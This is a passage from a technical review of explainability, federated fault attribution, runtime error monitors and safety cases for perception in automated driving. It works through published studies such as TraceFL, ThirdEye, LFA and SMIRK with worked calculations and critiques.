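Here cⱼ is the gradient, pₖ is the client's share of the data, wᵢ are the client's weights for that neuron, and zᵢ are the neuron's inputs in the global model. Gill and colleagues use the global model's inputs because a client's own model would produce different inputs that would not reflect how the other clients had changed the earlier layers.

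Take a single neuron with one input of 2 and a gradient of 0.5. Client A's weight is 0.1 and client B's is 0.9. Leaving out the data shares for the moment, as the published pseudocode does, A contributes 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and B contributes 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each contribution and divides by the sum:

A: e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^0.9) = 1.105 / (1.105 + 2.460) = 0.31

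B: e^0.9 / (e^0.1 + e^0.9) = 2.460 / (1.105 + 2.460) = 0.69

If the clients have equal amounts of data, the full formula also multiplies each contribution by 0.5. The contributions become 0.05 and 0.45, and the shares change to 0.40 and 0.60. B still ranks first, but its lead shrinks even though its part in the prediction hasn't changed. If the contributions were 1 and 9 instead, B's share would be 0.9997. The ranking is more informative than the shares, and an engineer shouldn't read 0.69 as "69% responsible".

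Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on six image and text datasets with four types of network. On correct predictions, it identified a responsible client in 99% of cases. To test it on errors, they gave one of ten clients wrong labels for a single class. For instance, they relabelled one type of tissue in colon images as fat, as a hospital might after a series of misdiagnoses. TraceFL found the faulty client in 99.3% of cases. FedDebug, which they tested only on the image datasets, found it in 32%.

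FedDebug depends heavily on clients being similar. At α = 0.3, where the clients' class mixes differed most, its accuracy averaged about 9% over the four image datasets, slightly below the 10% expected from choosing one of the ten clients at random. Part of the drop from its original 100% may also come from the milder fault, since the faulty client now had wrong labels for only one class.

TraceFL's own 99% needs a closer look because, on correct predictions, Gill and colleagues counted an answer as right if the client it named had training data with the predicted label. This test is meaningful when few clients have that label, but it would be almost worthless for common objects on the road. All eight of Cherukuri and colleagues' BDD100K clients had pedestrians in their data, so naming any of them for a pedestrian detection would count as right. The test on wrong labels is more convincing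 because only one client was at fault.

All of these tests used classifiers, and Gill and colleagues caution that TraceFL may not apply directly to other tasks. A detector has many outputs, so an engineer would have to choose one to trace, as with an attribution map. For a missed pedestrian, this could be the low pedestrian score of a well-placed candidate box. TraceFL might then assign a negative contribution to a fleet that had left similar pedestrians unlabelled. But if the detector misses leaning pedestrians because no fleet recorded enough of them, TraceFL will still rank the fleets even though none is at fault.

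TraceFL also considers only the clients in the latest round. In the largest experiment, ten of 1,000 clients took part in each round, and all ten started from a global model that earlier clients had shaped. A client that caused a fault five rounds ago may therefore not appear in the ranking. If the server has stored the earlier models, an engineer can repeat the analysis round by round.

An engineer can test TraceFL's answer much as they would test a heatmap, by removing the suspected cause. In the example with one neuron and equal amounts of data, the averaged weight is 0.5 and the neuron's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Without client B, the weight is 0.1 and the output is 0.2. With a gradient of 0.5, the score falls by roughly 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On a real detector, the engineer would average all the weights again without the suspect and check whether the error disappears, then repeat the test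 without another client that has a similar amount of data. If the error disappears both times, the result isn't evidence against the suspect in particular. Each test takes seconds and needs no help from the clients, but it removes only the excluded client's latest contribution, so a lasting repair may require retraining from an earlier round.

### Are heatmaps from a federated model less faithful?

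Some researchers have added heatmaps to federated detectors. Cherukuri and colleagues mention one detector that combines YOLOv7 with Grad-CAM, which produces the heatmaps, and CBAM, a module that gives more weight to some feature maps and image positions than to others. These heatmaps can't show which client's data led the detector to rely on the regions they highlight.

Federated training might also make the maps themselves less reliable. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, tested this in a small preprint on deepfakes, not driving. They trained a classifier to tell real faces from manipulated ones, both centrally and with five simulated clients, and explained its "fake" score with Grad-CAM. To measure faithfulness, they used AOPC, the average drop in the score as the highlighted pixels are removed:

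| Training | Accuracy (%) | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.3 | 0.069 |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.7 | 0.166 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.3 | 0.108 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.4 | 0.049 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.4 | −0.010 |

Shahid and Mehboob conclude that federated training preserves or improves faithfulness unless the clients differ extremely, and they count α = 0.3 among the good results. This contradicts their table, where the faithfulness score at α = 0.3 is 0.049, below the central model's 0.069. Elsewhere they describe this difference as small but statistically significant.

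The higher scores at α = 1.0 and 0.5 don't show that those maps are more faithful. Shahid and Mehboob replaced the removed pixels with a uniform colour and did not compare the result with removing pixels in random order. If the federated models react more strongly to blank patches anywhere in the image, their AOPC would rise even if the maps were poor. They also averaged over all test images, including real faces, for which the "fake" score starts near zero and can hardly fall.

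The result at α = 0.1 is also hard to interpret, because the classifier had failed. Five-sixths of the videos in the dataset are fakes. If the test images have the same mix, a program that always answered "fake" would be right 83% of the time, more often than this classifier. The average drop of −0.010 mainly shows that the classifier's score barely changed when Shahid and Mehboob removed the highlighted pixels, although they call its explanations "actively misleading".

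The average IoU between the most highlighted fifth of each federated map and that of the central map was between 0.51 and 0.55 for the three milder settings and 0.13 at α = 0.1. Two random selections of a fifth of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.11, so the overlap at α = 0.1 was barely above chance. This doesn't show which map was wrong, since each may be faithful to its own model.

Shahid and Mehboob report a perfect rank correlation between α and faithfulness, but they tested only four settings, and four values fall into a given order by chance one time in 24. They also used only one type of network and one explanation method. Their advice to measure faithfulness as well as accuracy before using a federated model is still sensible. A team working on a detector could measure faithfulness on the server's own road images, provided it includes a random-order comparison and sorts detections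 by their original confidence.

### Privacy against traceability

FedDebug and TraceFL both need access to each client's model, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. A developer therefore can't use either method as published while keeping individual updates secret from the server.

Some forms of privacy protection conflict less with debugging. In differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its update, which makes it harder to recover individual training examples but leaves the update visible. When Gill and colleagues added such noise in tests with a GPT text classifier, TraceFL still identified the right client every time. The global model's accuracy was 97.4% at the lowest noise level they report and 88.8% at the highest, so stronger protection may make the model worse.

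Another approach is to reveal sums of client updates over small groups. Gill and colleagues mention FedGT, a method for finding malicious clients under secure aggregation, and describe it as limited to 15 to 30 clients. The general idea is to put each client in more than one group and compare the group totals. For example, a server could arrange nine clients in a three-by-three grid and receive one combined model for each row and each column. If the models for the second row and the third column both perform badly on the server's test images, the client in both is probably faulty. The server needs only six totals and never sees an individual client's update, but each total combines three updates instead of nine, which gives each client less privacy. If two clients in different rows and columns were faulty, the test would only narrow the search to four clients.

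Clients could also test one another's models on their own data. Gill and colleagues reject this for small devices because it takes computing power and may expose private data. Computing power is less of a constraint if the clients are a few car companies with their own data centres, although these companies may not want competitors to have their models.

Engineers can also leave the images where they are and send the analysis to them. Each client computes heatmaps for its own failures, counts the highlighted features and returns only the counts. It can run the editing tests locally too. Secure aggregation suits this well, since engineers looking for a failure group mainly need totals. Suppose the data in the case of the leaning pedestrians had come from three fleets:

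| | Leaning, missed | Leaning, detected | Upright, missed | Upright, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 31 | 4 | 30 | 55 |
| Fleet B | 17 | 1 | 20 | 34 |
| Fleet C | 10 | 3 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 58 | 8 | 62 | 112 |

The server would receive only the last row, which would still show that 48% of the missed pedestrians were leaning, compared with 7% of the detected ones. That difference is enough to justify an editing test. If the fleets then replaced the leaning people with upright ones and reported that the detector found 45 of the 58, the engineers would have the same evidence for the cause as before, without seeing any frames.

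This works only if each client can identify the pedestrians it missed. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui assumed that every client had labelled data, which a company with annotators may have but a customer's car usually doesn't. A car could look for cases in which its lidar detected a pedestrian and its camera didn't, but this would leave out any pedestrian that both sensors missed. The car also needs time to compute the explanations. A parked car might have enough time for ODAM's quick gradient maps, but finding time for the thousands of detector runs that D-RISE needs would be much harder.

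The engineers also have to decide in advance what to count. In the original case, they noticed the leaning only when they looked at the images again. Someone at each fleet would have to review the images, and all the fleets would need the same definition of "leaning". Returning the heatmaps themselves would give the engineers more information, but a detailed heatmap can reveal private information, such as a person's outline and position.

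Totals can also hide a fault in one fleet. If fleet A's cameras were mounted too low and caused most of its misses, the last row of the table would not show it. To make such a fault traceable, the clients could agree to store their separate updates and local counts in encrypted form and release them only after a serious failure. They would have to agree before training starts, because nobody can recover the separate updates from their sum. A developer that will later have to show an assessor where its training data came from has another reason to arrange this early.

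## Explanations as warning signals while the car is driving

Engineers who debug a detector can study a heatmap by eye, but a runtime monitor needs a number that software can compare with a threshold. Researchers compute this number from a heatmap or from the network's internal features. If the number crosses the threshold, the car can slow down, stop or ask a person to take over.

Besides catching errors early and with few false alarms, a monitor should do better than a cheaper signal, such as the detector's own confidence.

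### ThirdEye: alarms from unusual heatmaps

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor for DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that steers a simulated car. DAVE-2 is not a detector. It takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle. In normal driving, its heatmaps mostly highlight the lane, but before the car leaves the road they may also highlight the background. ThirdEye turns such changes into an alarm:

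1. Compute a SmoothGrad map of the steering angle from 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. Reduce the map to one score. This can be its average heat, its average change since the previous image, or the error a second network makes in reconstructing it after training on maps from normal driving.
3. Take the highest score in each one-second window.
4. Raise an alarm if this score is above a threshold that only 5% of windows in normal driving should exceed.

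Suppose a heat map has two parts, the lane and the trees, and their values change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). The changes are −0.6 and +0.6, which the published formula averages to zero. But the published scores are all positive, so the software probably averages the absolute values, which gives 0.6.

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 71 simulated laps, in which the car left the road 349 times. In 51 laps, DAVE-2 drove in rain, snow, fog or darkness after training only in sunshine. In the other 20, deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 drove in sunshine. The version of ThirdEye that used the change between maps anticipated 99% of the failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct.

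The baseline for comparison was SelfOracle, a monitor from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) that uses no information from inside the steering network. SelfOracle compresses and reconstructs each camera image, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. It predicted 86% of the failures, and 31% of its alarms were correct.

### A second test with a simpler rival

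Another comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), shares two authors with the earlier ThirdEye paper and adds deep ensembles, which are copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. The warning signal is how much the copies disagree. Suppose five copies choose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees in sunshine, and −6, 0, 2, 4 and 10 degrees in snow. The average is 2 degrees both times, but the variance rises from 0.4 to 27.2.

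Both studies combined precision and recall in a score called F3:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

This score favours recall. A monitor with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 1 scores 0.81, while one with the two values reversed scores 0.32. These are the averages over three sets of simulations, in per cent:

| Monitor | Precision, 2022 | Recall, 2022 | F3, 2022 | Precision, 2024 | Recall, 2024 | F3, 2024 |
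|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 44 | 99 | 85 | 24 | 88 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 31 | 86 | 57 | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| Ensemble of 5 | – | – | – | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | – | – | – | 96 | 94 | 94 |

ThirdEye did better than SelfOracle in a 2022 comparison but worse in a 2024 one by Grewal and colleagues. The 2024 comparison used 265 failures, matched the windows to each recording's frame rate, and used the best alarm threshold for each monitor. Grewal and colleagues chose the thresholds and ensemble sizes using the same failures they tested on, which may make the results look better than they should, although the ensembles did well at every threshold they tried.

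The ensemble's main advantage was fewer false alarms. Three seconds before a failure, ThirdEye's recall was 82% and the five-network ensemble's was 84%, but 76% of ThirdEye's alarms were false, compared with 29% of the ensemble's. The ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds per image. Grewal and colleagues describe ThirdEye as 105 times slower than ensembles, which means it took at least a quarter of a second per image.

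Failures are much rarer in ordinary driving than in these tests, so a larger share of alarms would be false. At ThirdEye's threshold, about 5% of normal one-second windows trigger an alarm, or 180 alarms an hour. The five-network ensemble's threshold should trigger an alarm in 0.1% of windows, or about four an hour.

### Predicting missed objects from internal features

A steering network always outputs an angle, so there is always a number to explain. A detector that misses a pedestrian may output no box for her. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, get around this by using the detector's features for the whole image. Their method, Layer Feature Attention, works in three steps:

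1. Take the feature maps from four stages of the detector and average each one over the whole image. This gives 256 numbers for the earliest stage and 2,048 for the last.
2. Convert the four lists to the same length and combine them with a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each stage.
3. Output an estimate of whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame.

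To train the monitor, Keser and Knoll ran the finished detector on labelled images it had not trained on. They marked a frame as an error if any vehicle or person had no predicted box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. They then tested the monitor on further images and compared it with one that used only the detector's confidence scores.

They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a random frame with an error gets a higher warning score than a random frame without one. A value of 0.5 means the warning score is no better than guessing.

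| Dataset and detector | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, LFA | Error frames missed, confidence | Error frames missed, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.912 | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.842 | 31.3% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.805 | 41.9% | 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.716 | 16.5% | 3.1% |

LFA ranked frames better than confidence did in all four settings, but the gains on BDD100K were small. For DETR on BDD100K, LFA missed far fewer errors than confidence did, even though their AUROCs were nearly equal. Most of that difference is probably because LFA raises alarms more readily. For DETR on KITTI, LFA missed more errors than confidence did, while a simpler monitor that used only the last stage missed 6.0% of errors.

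Keser and Knoll do not report false-alarm rates, but their figures limit how low these can be. If recall rises ever more slowly as the monitor allows more false alarms, which is the usual pattern, then:

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 + recall − 2 × AUROC

For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, this gives 1 + 0.969 − 2 × 0.716 = 0.537. LFA therefore caught nearly all the error frames, but it also raised an alarm on at least 54% of the frames without errors. For the confidence monitor, the minimum is 43%.

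LFA takes less than a millisecond, so it can run on every frame. It also outputs the weight it gave each stage of the detector. On KITTI, the second stage got the most weight (0.50), and on BDD100K the third did (0.67). These weights show how the monitor makes its prediction, but they don't identify the missed object or explain why the detector missed it.

### Readable rules about driving conditions

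In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) predict errors from driving conditions instead of the detector's features. The inputs are weather, road type, time of day, and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. Their monitor groups similar conditions around a typical example and learns a rule for each group, such as "if the conditions resemble this dark city street, expect a miss".

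The rules are fuzzy, meaning that a scene can belong to a group to some degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / σ²)

Here the distance is between the scene and the group's typical example, and σ is the group's spread. A scene at distance σ has a membership of 0.5, and one at 2σ has a membership of 0.2.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, using a YOLOv5 detector's misses. It learned ten rules, two of which predicted misses. One applies to city streets on clear nights with a brightness of about 18, and the other to city streets on overcast days with a brightness of about 111. A person can read these rules and compare them with experience, but they only identify conditions in which misses are common and don't explain the cause. The weather, road type and time of day came from labels in the dataset, so a car would need other software to supply them.

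For the test, they used 2,626 other images and kept the 87% that fell within the conditions they had judged suitable for the detector. They counted a miss as hazardous if the missed car was in a marked region ahead. They did not compare the monitor with the detector's confidence, but they did include random alarms and three standard classifiers. These percentages are calculated from their results:

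| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms but caught none of the hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions, but about 11 images with hazardous misses remained. That is too few to establish much either way, since random alarms on 3% of images would also have caught none of them about 70% of the time. The test does not support their claim that the monitor increased safety more than the alternatives did.

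The fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of all misses. At least 40% of the images contained a missed object, but only about 0.5% contained a hazardous miss. A monitor like LFA, which predicts any miss, could therefore be right most of the time and still interrupt the drive mainly for harmless errors.

### Predicting a bad plan from its attribution map

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, studied three networks that plan a path directly from six camera images: BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. They divided the images into regions and searched for a set of regions S with a high value of:

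F(S) = −a × (path change when only S is visible) + b × (path change when S is hidden)

The weights a and b control the balance between the two parts. A good set of regions is enough to reproduce the planned path, and hiding those regions changes the path a lot. Each region's heat is the amount it adds to F when the search selects it.

Yang and colleagues then reduced each map to three numbers. Entropy measures how evenly the heat is spread over all the images, spatial variance measures how widely it is spread within each image, and the Gini coefficient measures how unevenly it is divided among the cameras. The Gini coefficient ranges from 0, when all six cameras have equal heat, to 0.83, when one camera has all of it. They expected a planner to be at greater risk when it relied on a small area or a single camera.

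They tested the idea on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. These are recorded drives, so the planned paths never steered a car, and a "collision" meant that a planned path overlapped a labelled object. A simple statistical model combined the three numbers to predict collisions. On scenes left out of the fitting, its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.78 across the three planners, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 for a similar model based on the number and layout of visible objects.

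The numbers also predicted how far the planned path would be from the human driver's, though less well. When Yang and colleagues flagged the 10% of moments with the highest predicted error, they caught 40% to 42% of the worst 10% of paths, and about 60% of the flags were false alarms.

The car's current speed predicted UniAD's path error better than the attribution map did (rank correlation 0.40 versus 0.30). Combining the map with speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation to 0.48, so the map did add information. Speed did not help predict UniAD's collisions (AUROC 0.51). Yang and colleagues did not compare the maps with a measure of the planner's confidence.

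Computing one map took between 174 and 1,270 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 2.4 kilometres in 174 seconds, so this method is too slow to warn a moving car, but it can help engineers choose which recordings to examine.

### False alarms, missed errors and delay compared

The four systems predict different events, so their percentages can't be ranked directly:

| System | Errors missed | False alarms | Computing time | Simple baseline |
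|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 1% of failures in 2022, 12% in 2024 | 56% of alarms in 2022, 76% in 2024 | At least 0.25 s per image | Worse than an ensemble of five networks |
| LFA | 3% to 21% of error frames | Not reported, but at least 54% of error-free frames in one setting | Under 0.001 s | Ranks frames better than confidence, sometimes only slightly |
| Fuzzy rules | All of about 11 hazardous misses | 3% of images | Not reported | No evidence of an advantage over random alarms |
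| Planning attribution | About 60% of the worst paths when flagging 10% | About 60% of flags | 174 to 1,270 s per map | Better than object counts, but worse than speed for UniAD's path error |

LFA has the best evidence of an advantage over a detector's own confidence, but it uses the detector's features directly rather than computing a heatmap. The two systems that compute heatmaps are slower than their simple alternatives, and each performed worse than one of them in at least one test.

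An alarm also has to come early enough. Handing control to a human driver usually takes a few seconds, according to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024). ThirdEye's three seconds of warning, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres, might just be enough. LFA and the fuzzy rules judge the current frame, so the time available depends on how far away the missed object is.

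### A useful warning need not be a faithful explanation

A heatmap score can predict errors even if the heatmap doesn't match what the network computes, because the score and the errors may have a common cause. Suppose a detector makes errors in 100 of 200 snowy frames and in 40 of 800 clear ones. A monitor with no access to the detector could count white pixels and flag every snowy frame. It would catch 100 of the 140 errors (71%), and half of its alarms would be correct. If snow also changes the texture of a heatmap, a score based on the heatmap could predict errors just by detecting snow.

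Engineers can test for this by randomising the network's weights, as in the faithfulness tests, and recomputing the warning scores. If the scores still predict the original network's errors, they depend mainly on the image and not on what the network learned.

ThirdEye's simplest score, average heat, is an example of a warning that works without a sound explanation behind it. Stocco and colleagues chose it because they expected heat to fall when the network's attention scattered before a failure. But as they describe the alarm, it goes off when the score rises above the threshold. This version still anticipated 89% of the failures, even though the heat apparently rose instead of falling.

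Yang and colleagues repeated their study with maps from RISE, which did worse on deletion and insertion tests. The AUROC for collisions fell from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.73, so the less faithful maps still gave some warning of collisions. More faithful maps may give better warnings, but comparing two methods isn't enough to establish this.

The ensembles gave the best warnings for the steering network but provided no explanations. They also did not measure the uncertainty of the network that was driving, since Grewal and colleagues trained new copies and ran them on images from earlier drives. A reliable alarm is enough for a car that only has to slow down. An explanation could be useful if it helped the car choose between responses, for example by showing that one camera was dirty and the car should rely on lidar, but none of the four studies tested this.

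### Reasons given in words

Some driving models combine vision and language and can generate a reason for their actions, such as "slowing down for a pedestrian". Atakishiyev and colleagues class these reasons as intrinsic explanations, which come from the driving model itself rather than a separate tool. Even so, the stated reason may not have influenced the action. The model may have learned to produce sentences that fit the scene while basing its actions on something else.

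In the earlier example from a rainy drive, the model's reason mentioned the obstacle on the left, but its output was still a left turn. One example can't show how often this happens. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* proposes running a model without its image, which can expose reasons that don't come from the camera. But a reason based on the camera image may still have had no effect on the action.

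Editing the pedestrian out of the image can test for that effect. If the car still slows down, she was not necessary for the decision, regardless of the model's explanation.

A monitor could also raise an alarm when the stated reason conflicts with the planned action, as it did in the left turn. Engineers would have to measure how often such conflicts come before real errors and how often they result only from poor wording. The monitor would raise no alarm if the stated reason fit the plan but the plan was based on something else.

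## What a safety case for perception has to show

Suppose a detector finds stop signs in 95% of camera frames, and a runtime monitor catches half of the detector's misses. An assessor still doesn't know how often the car will fail to stop at a junction. That depends on how the misses are spread across the signs, what the tracker and planner do after a miss, and how many stop signs the car passes. A safety case has to connect these facts in an argument that someone else can check.

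### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that the developer wants the assessor to accept, such as "the car stops at stop signs". In the argument, the developer divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to support it. The smaller claims might be that the detector reports the sign in time, the tracker keeps track of it, the planner commands braking and the brakes work. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the smallest claims directly. Developers often draw this structure as a tree.

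*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) follows a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby that every step inside the tree should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. The argument generalises from test results only at the bottom of the tree, so an assessor can see where the uncertainty enters.

Four standards cover different parts of this work:

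| Standard | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | Evidence that a malfunction, such as a failed memory chip, does not create an unreasonable risk |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built but not well enough, and foreseeable misuse | A search for the conditions that trigger hazards, and measurable criteria for acceptable risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI system and its data, verification, a record of known weaknesses, and a safety argument |
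| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | A complete safety case and an independent assessment of it, with no fixed pass mark for performance |

ISO 26262 covers cases where a pedestrian goes undetected because the camera has failed, while ISO 21448 covers those where the camera and computer work correctly but the detector mistakes her for background. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that a system can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be dangerous because its perception is inadequate.

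Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the kind of criterion that ISO 21448 requires as a ratio:

probability of situations in which the system behaves acceptably / probability of all situations the case covers ≥ acceptance criterion

Common situations count more toward the failure rate than rare ones, but nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, so any measured rate is an approximation. Burton concludes that testing the system from outside is usually not enough, and that developers also need evidence about the causes and types of its errors.

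### A stop-sign detector, requirement by requirement

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. The component is a camera detector for road signs. The analysis starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and arrives at three safety requirements:

- The detector correctly detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
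- Where there is no stop sign, it reports none in more than 99% of frames. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the most natural reading.)
- It places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins translates these into two requirements for the network. Its mAP for stop signs must be at least 0.90, and it must keep that score across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage to the sign and obstruction. Five further requirements cover the data:

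| Requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | Another camera took them, but its performance is comparable and the resolution is identical |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that don't apply in the UK |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Annotators receive training, and reviewers check a random sample |
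| Every type of sign has the same number of examples | The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
| The data cover every viable combination of conditions | The developers add artificial images, because heavy rain is too rare |

The developers then train many versions of a YOLO detector, starting from a network used in an autonomous truck. Of the versions that meet both network requirements, they choose the one that best balances misses and false detections. People who took no part in development assemble the verification set, which includes difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen detector keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

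The evidence consists of data checks, a development log, test results and a robustness analysis, with no heatmap or other explanation of the detector's outputs. Hawkins points out that the example leaves out some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, so it can't show whether explanations would be useful for meeting those.

### One mAP for three safety requirements

Hawkins uses mAP because it combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes. But a detector can reach 0.90 and still break the safety requirements. For example, a detector might find 90% of the stop signs in the test frames with no false detections, and never find the other 10% at any confidence cut-off. Its average precision is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90, which passes, but it misses twice as many signs as the first safety requirement allows.

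The position requirement has a similar gap. Suppose a stop sign 80 metres away is 10 by 10 pixels in the image, and the detector draws a box of 7.5 by 7.5 pixels around the same centre. The IoU is 56.25 / 100 = 0.56, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the software estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place the sign at 80 / 0.75 = 107 metres, an error of 27 metres when the limit is 1.2 metres.

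Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the link between IoU and distance. The proposed check is to show that a box with too low an IoU also breaks the distance limit. But the safety case needs to show the reverse, that every box that breaks the distance limit also fails the IoU test. Otherwise, a badly placed box can count as a correct detection of a sign.

A developer could avoid both problems by measuring each requirement directly and reporting recall within 80 metres at the cut-off the car will use, the share of frames with a false stop sign, and the position error in metres. mAP would still be useful for comparing versions of the detector during development.

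### Ten misses in a row

Even a direct measurement of 95% recall would leave a gap, because it counts frames and the car has to stop at signs. The camera takes many frames as the car approaches a sign, so the software has several chances to detect it. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row would be:

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

But the frames are not independent. If a branch hides most of the sign, it may hide it in all ten frames, and the probability of ten misses is then close to the probability of meeting such a branch. Two invented detectors, each tested on 1,000 signs with ten frames per sign, show how much this matters:

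| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed | 500 of 10,000 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Pattern of misses | Random | Every frame of 50 signs |
| Recall per frame | 95% | 95% |
| Signs missed in all ten frames | Almost certainly none | 50 |

Both detectors meet the requirement, but a car with detector B would drive past one stop sign in 20. False detections can cluster too. A round red advertisement may look like a stop sign in every frame until the car has passed it.

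The example sets no limit on misses in a row, although Burton lists such a limit among the requirements a developer can set. Hawkins's analysis begins with missed signs per 1,000 miles, so the test should count signs as well as images, which takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the detector completely misses fewer than one sign in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 different signs, chosen to represent the roads in question, with no complete misses. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type, and several images may show the same sign.

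The example sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. It doesn't mention keeping images of the same physical sign together, so the test may include signs that also appear in the training images.

### What a haze level of 0.5 means on the road

The listed conditions have four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obstruction and damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Some conditions can't occur together, but with 1,200 images per type of sign, the original data cannot include even one example of each combination. Artificial images can fill the gaps, but the developer then has to show that artificial rain affects the detector the same way real rain does. In Hawkins's example, a random sample of the generated images is checked for relevance and accuracy, which is a weaker test.

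Hawkins aims to show that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but reports only an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, with no human results for comparison. The example also doesn't convert haze into visibility in metres, which an operator would need to decide when the car must stop driving. DeepCert, the tool that produced the result, comes from a paper on image classifiers, so a developer who uses it for a detector should explain how the analysis treats the position of the boxes as well as their labels.

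### SMIRK, a published case with test results

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network then rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. Like the SelfOracle monitor, this network bases its decision on how well it can reconstruct the image.

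The operational design domain is small: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case takes 34 separate documents and other items of evidence. A team that had not developed the detector tested it on people and shapes that were absent from the training data. These are the results, with each limit as Borg and colleagues first state it:

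| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the filter meets all the requirements. But for runs of five frames, they use a limit of 3% in their results table, while the requirement is that 99% of runs must pass. Under the original wording, neither version meets every requirement, because the detector alone has too many false detections and the filter causes too many repeated misses.

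Unlike the stop-sign example, SMIRK has a requirement for consecutive frames, and its results show that misses cluster. With the filter, the system missed 2.0% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame runs would contain two or more, but the measured share was about six times that. The design adds to the clustering because once the filter rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames.

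Adding the filter also made the system miss a male construction worker more often, which Borg and colleagues don't discuss. The other people in the verification images are a woman in business clothes and a child. Total misses rose from 4,255 to 7,017, and 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the worker. All of the additional misses happened within 50 metres. If the three people appear about equally often at that range, as the test design suggests, the system missed the worker in 8% to 9% of images, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group, but the filtered system missed fewer than 1% of them within 80 metres.

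The filter's training images showed three people in casual or business clothes, so it may have rejected the worker because of the clothing. Nobody has tested this. An engineer could put the worker's clothes on one of the other figures in the simulator and count how often the filter rejects that figure.

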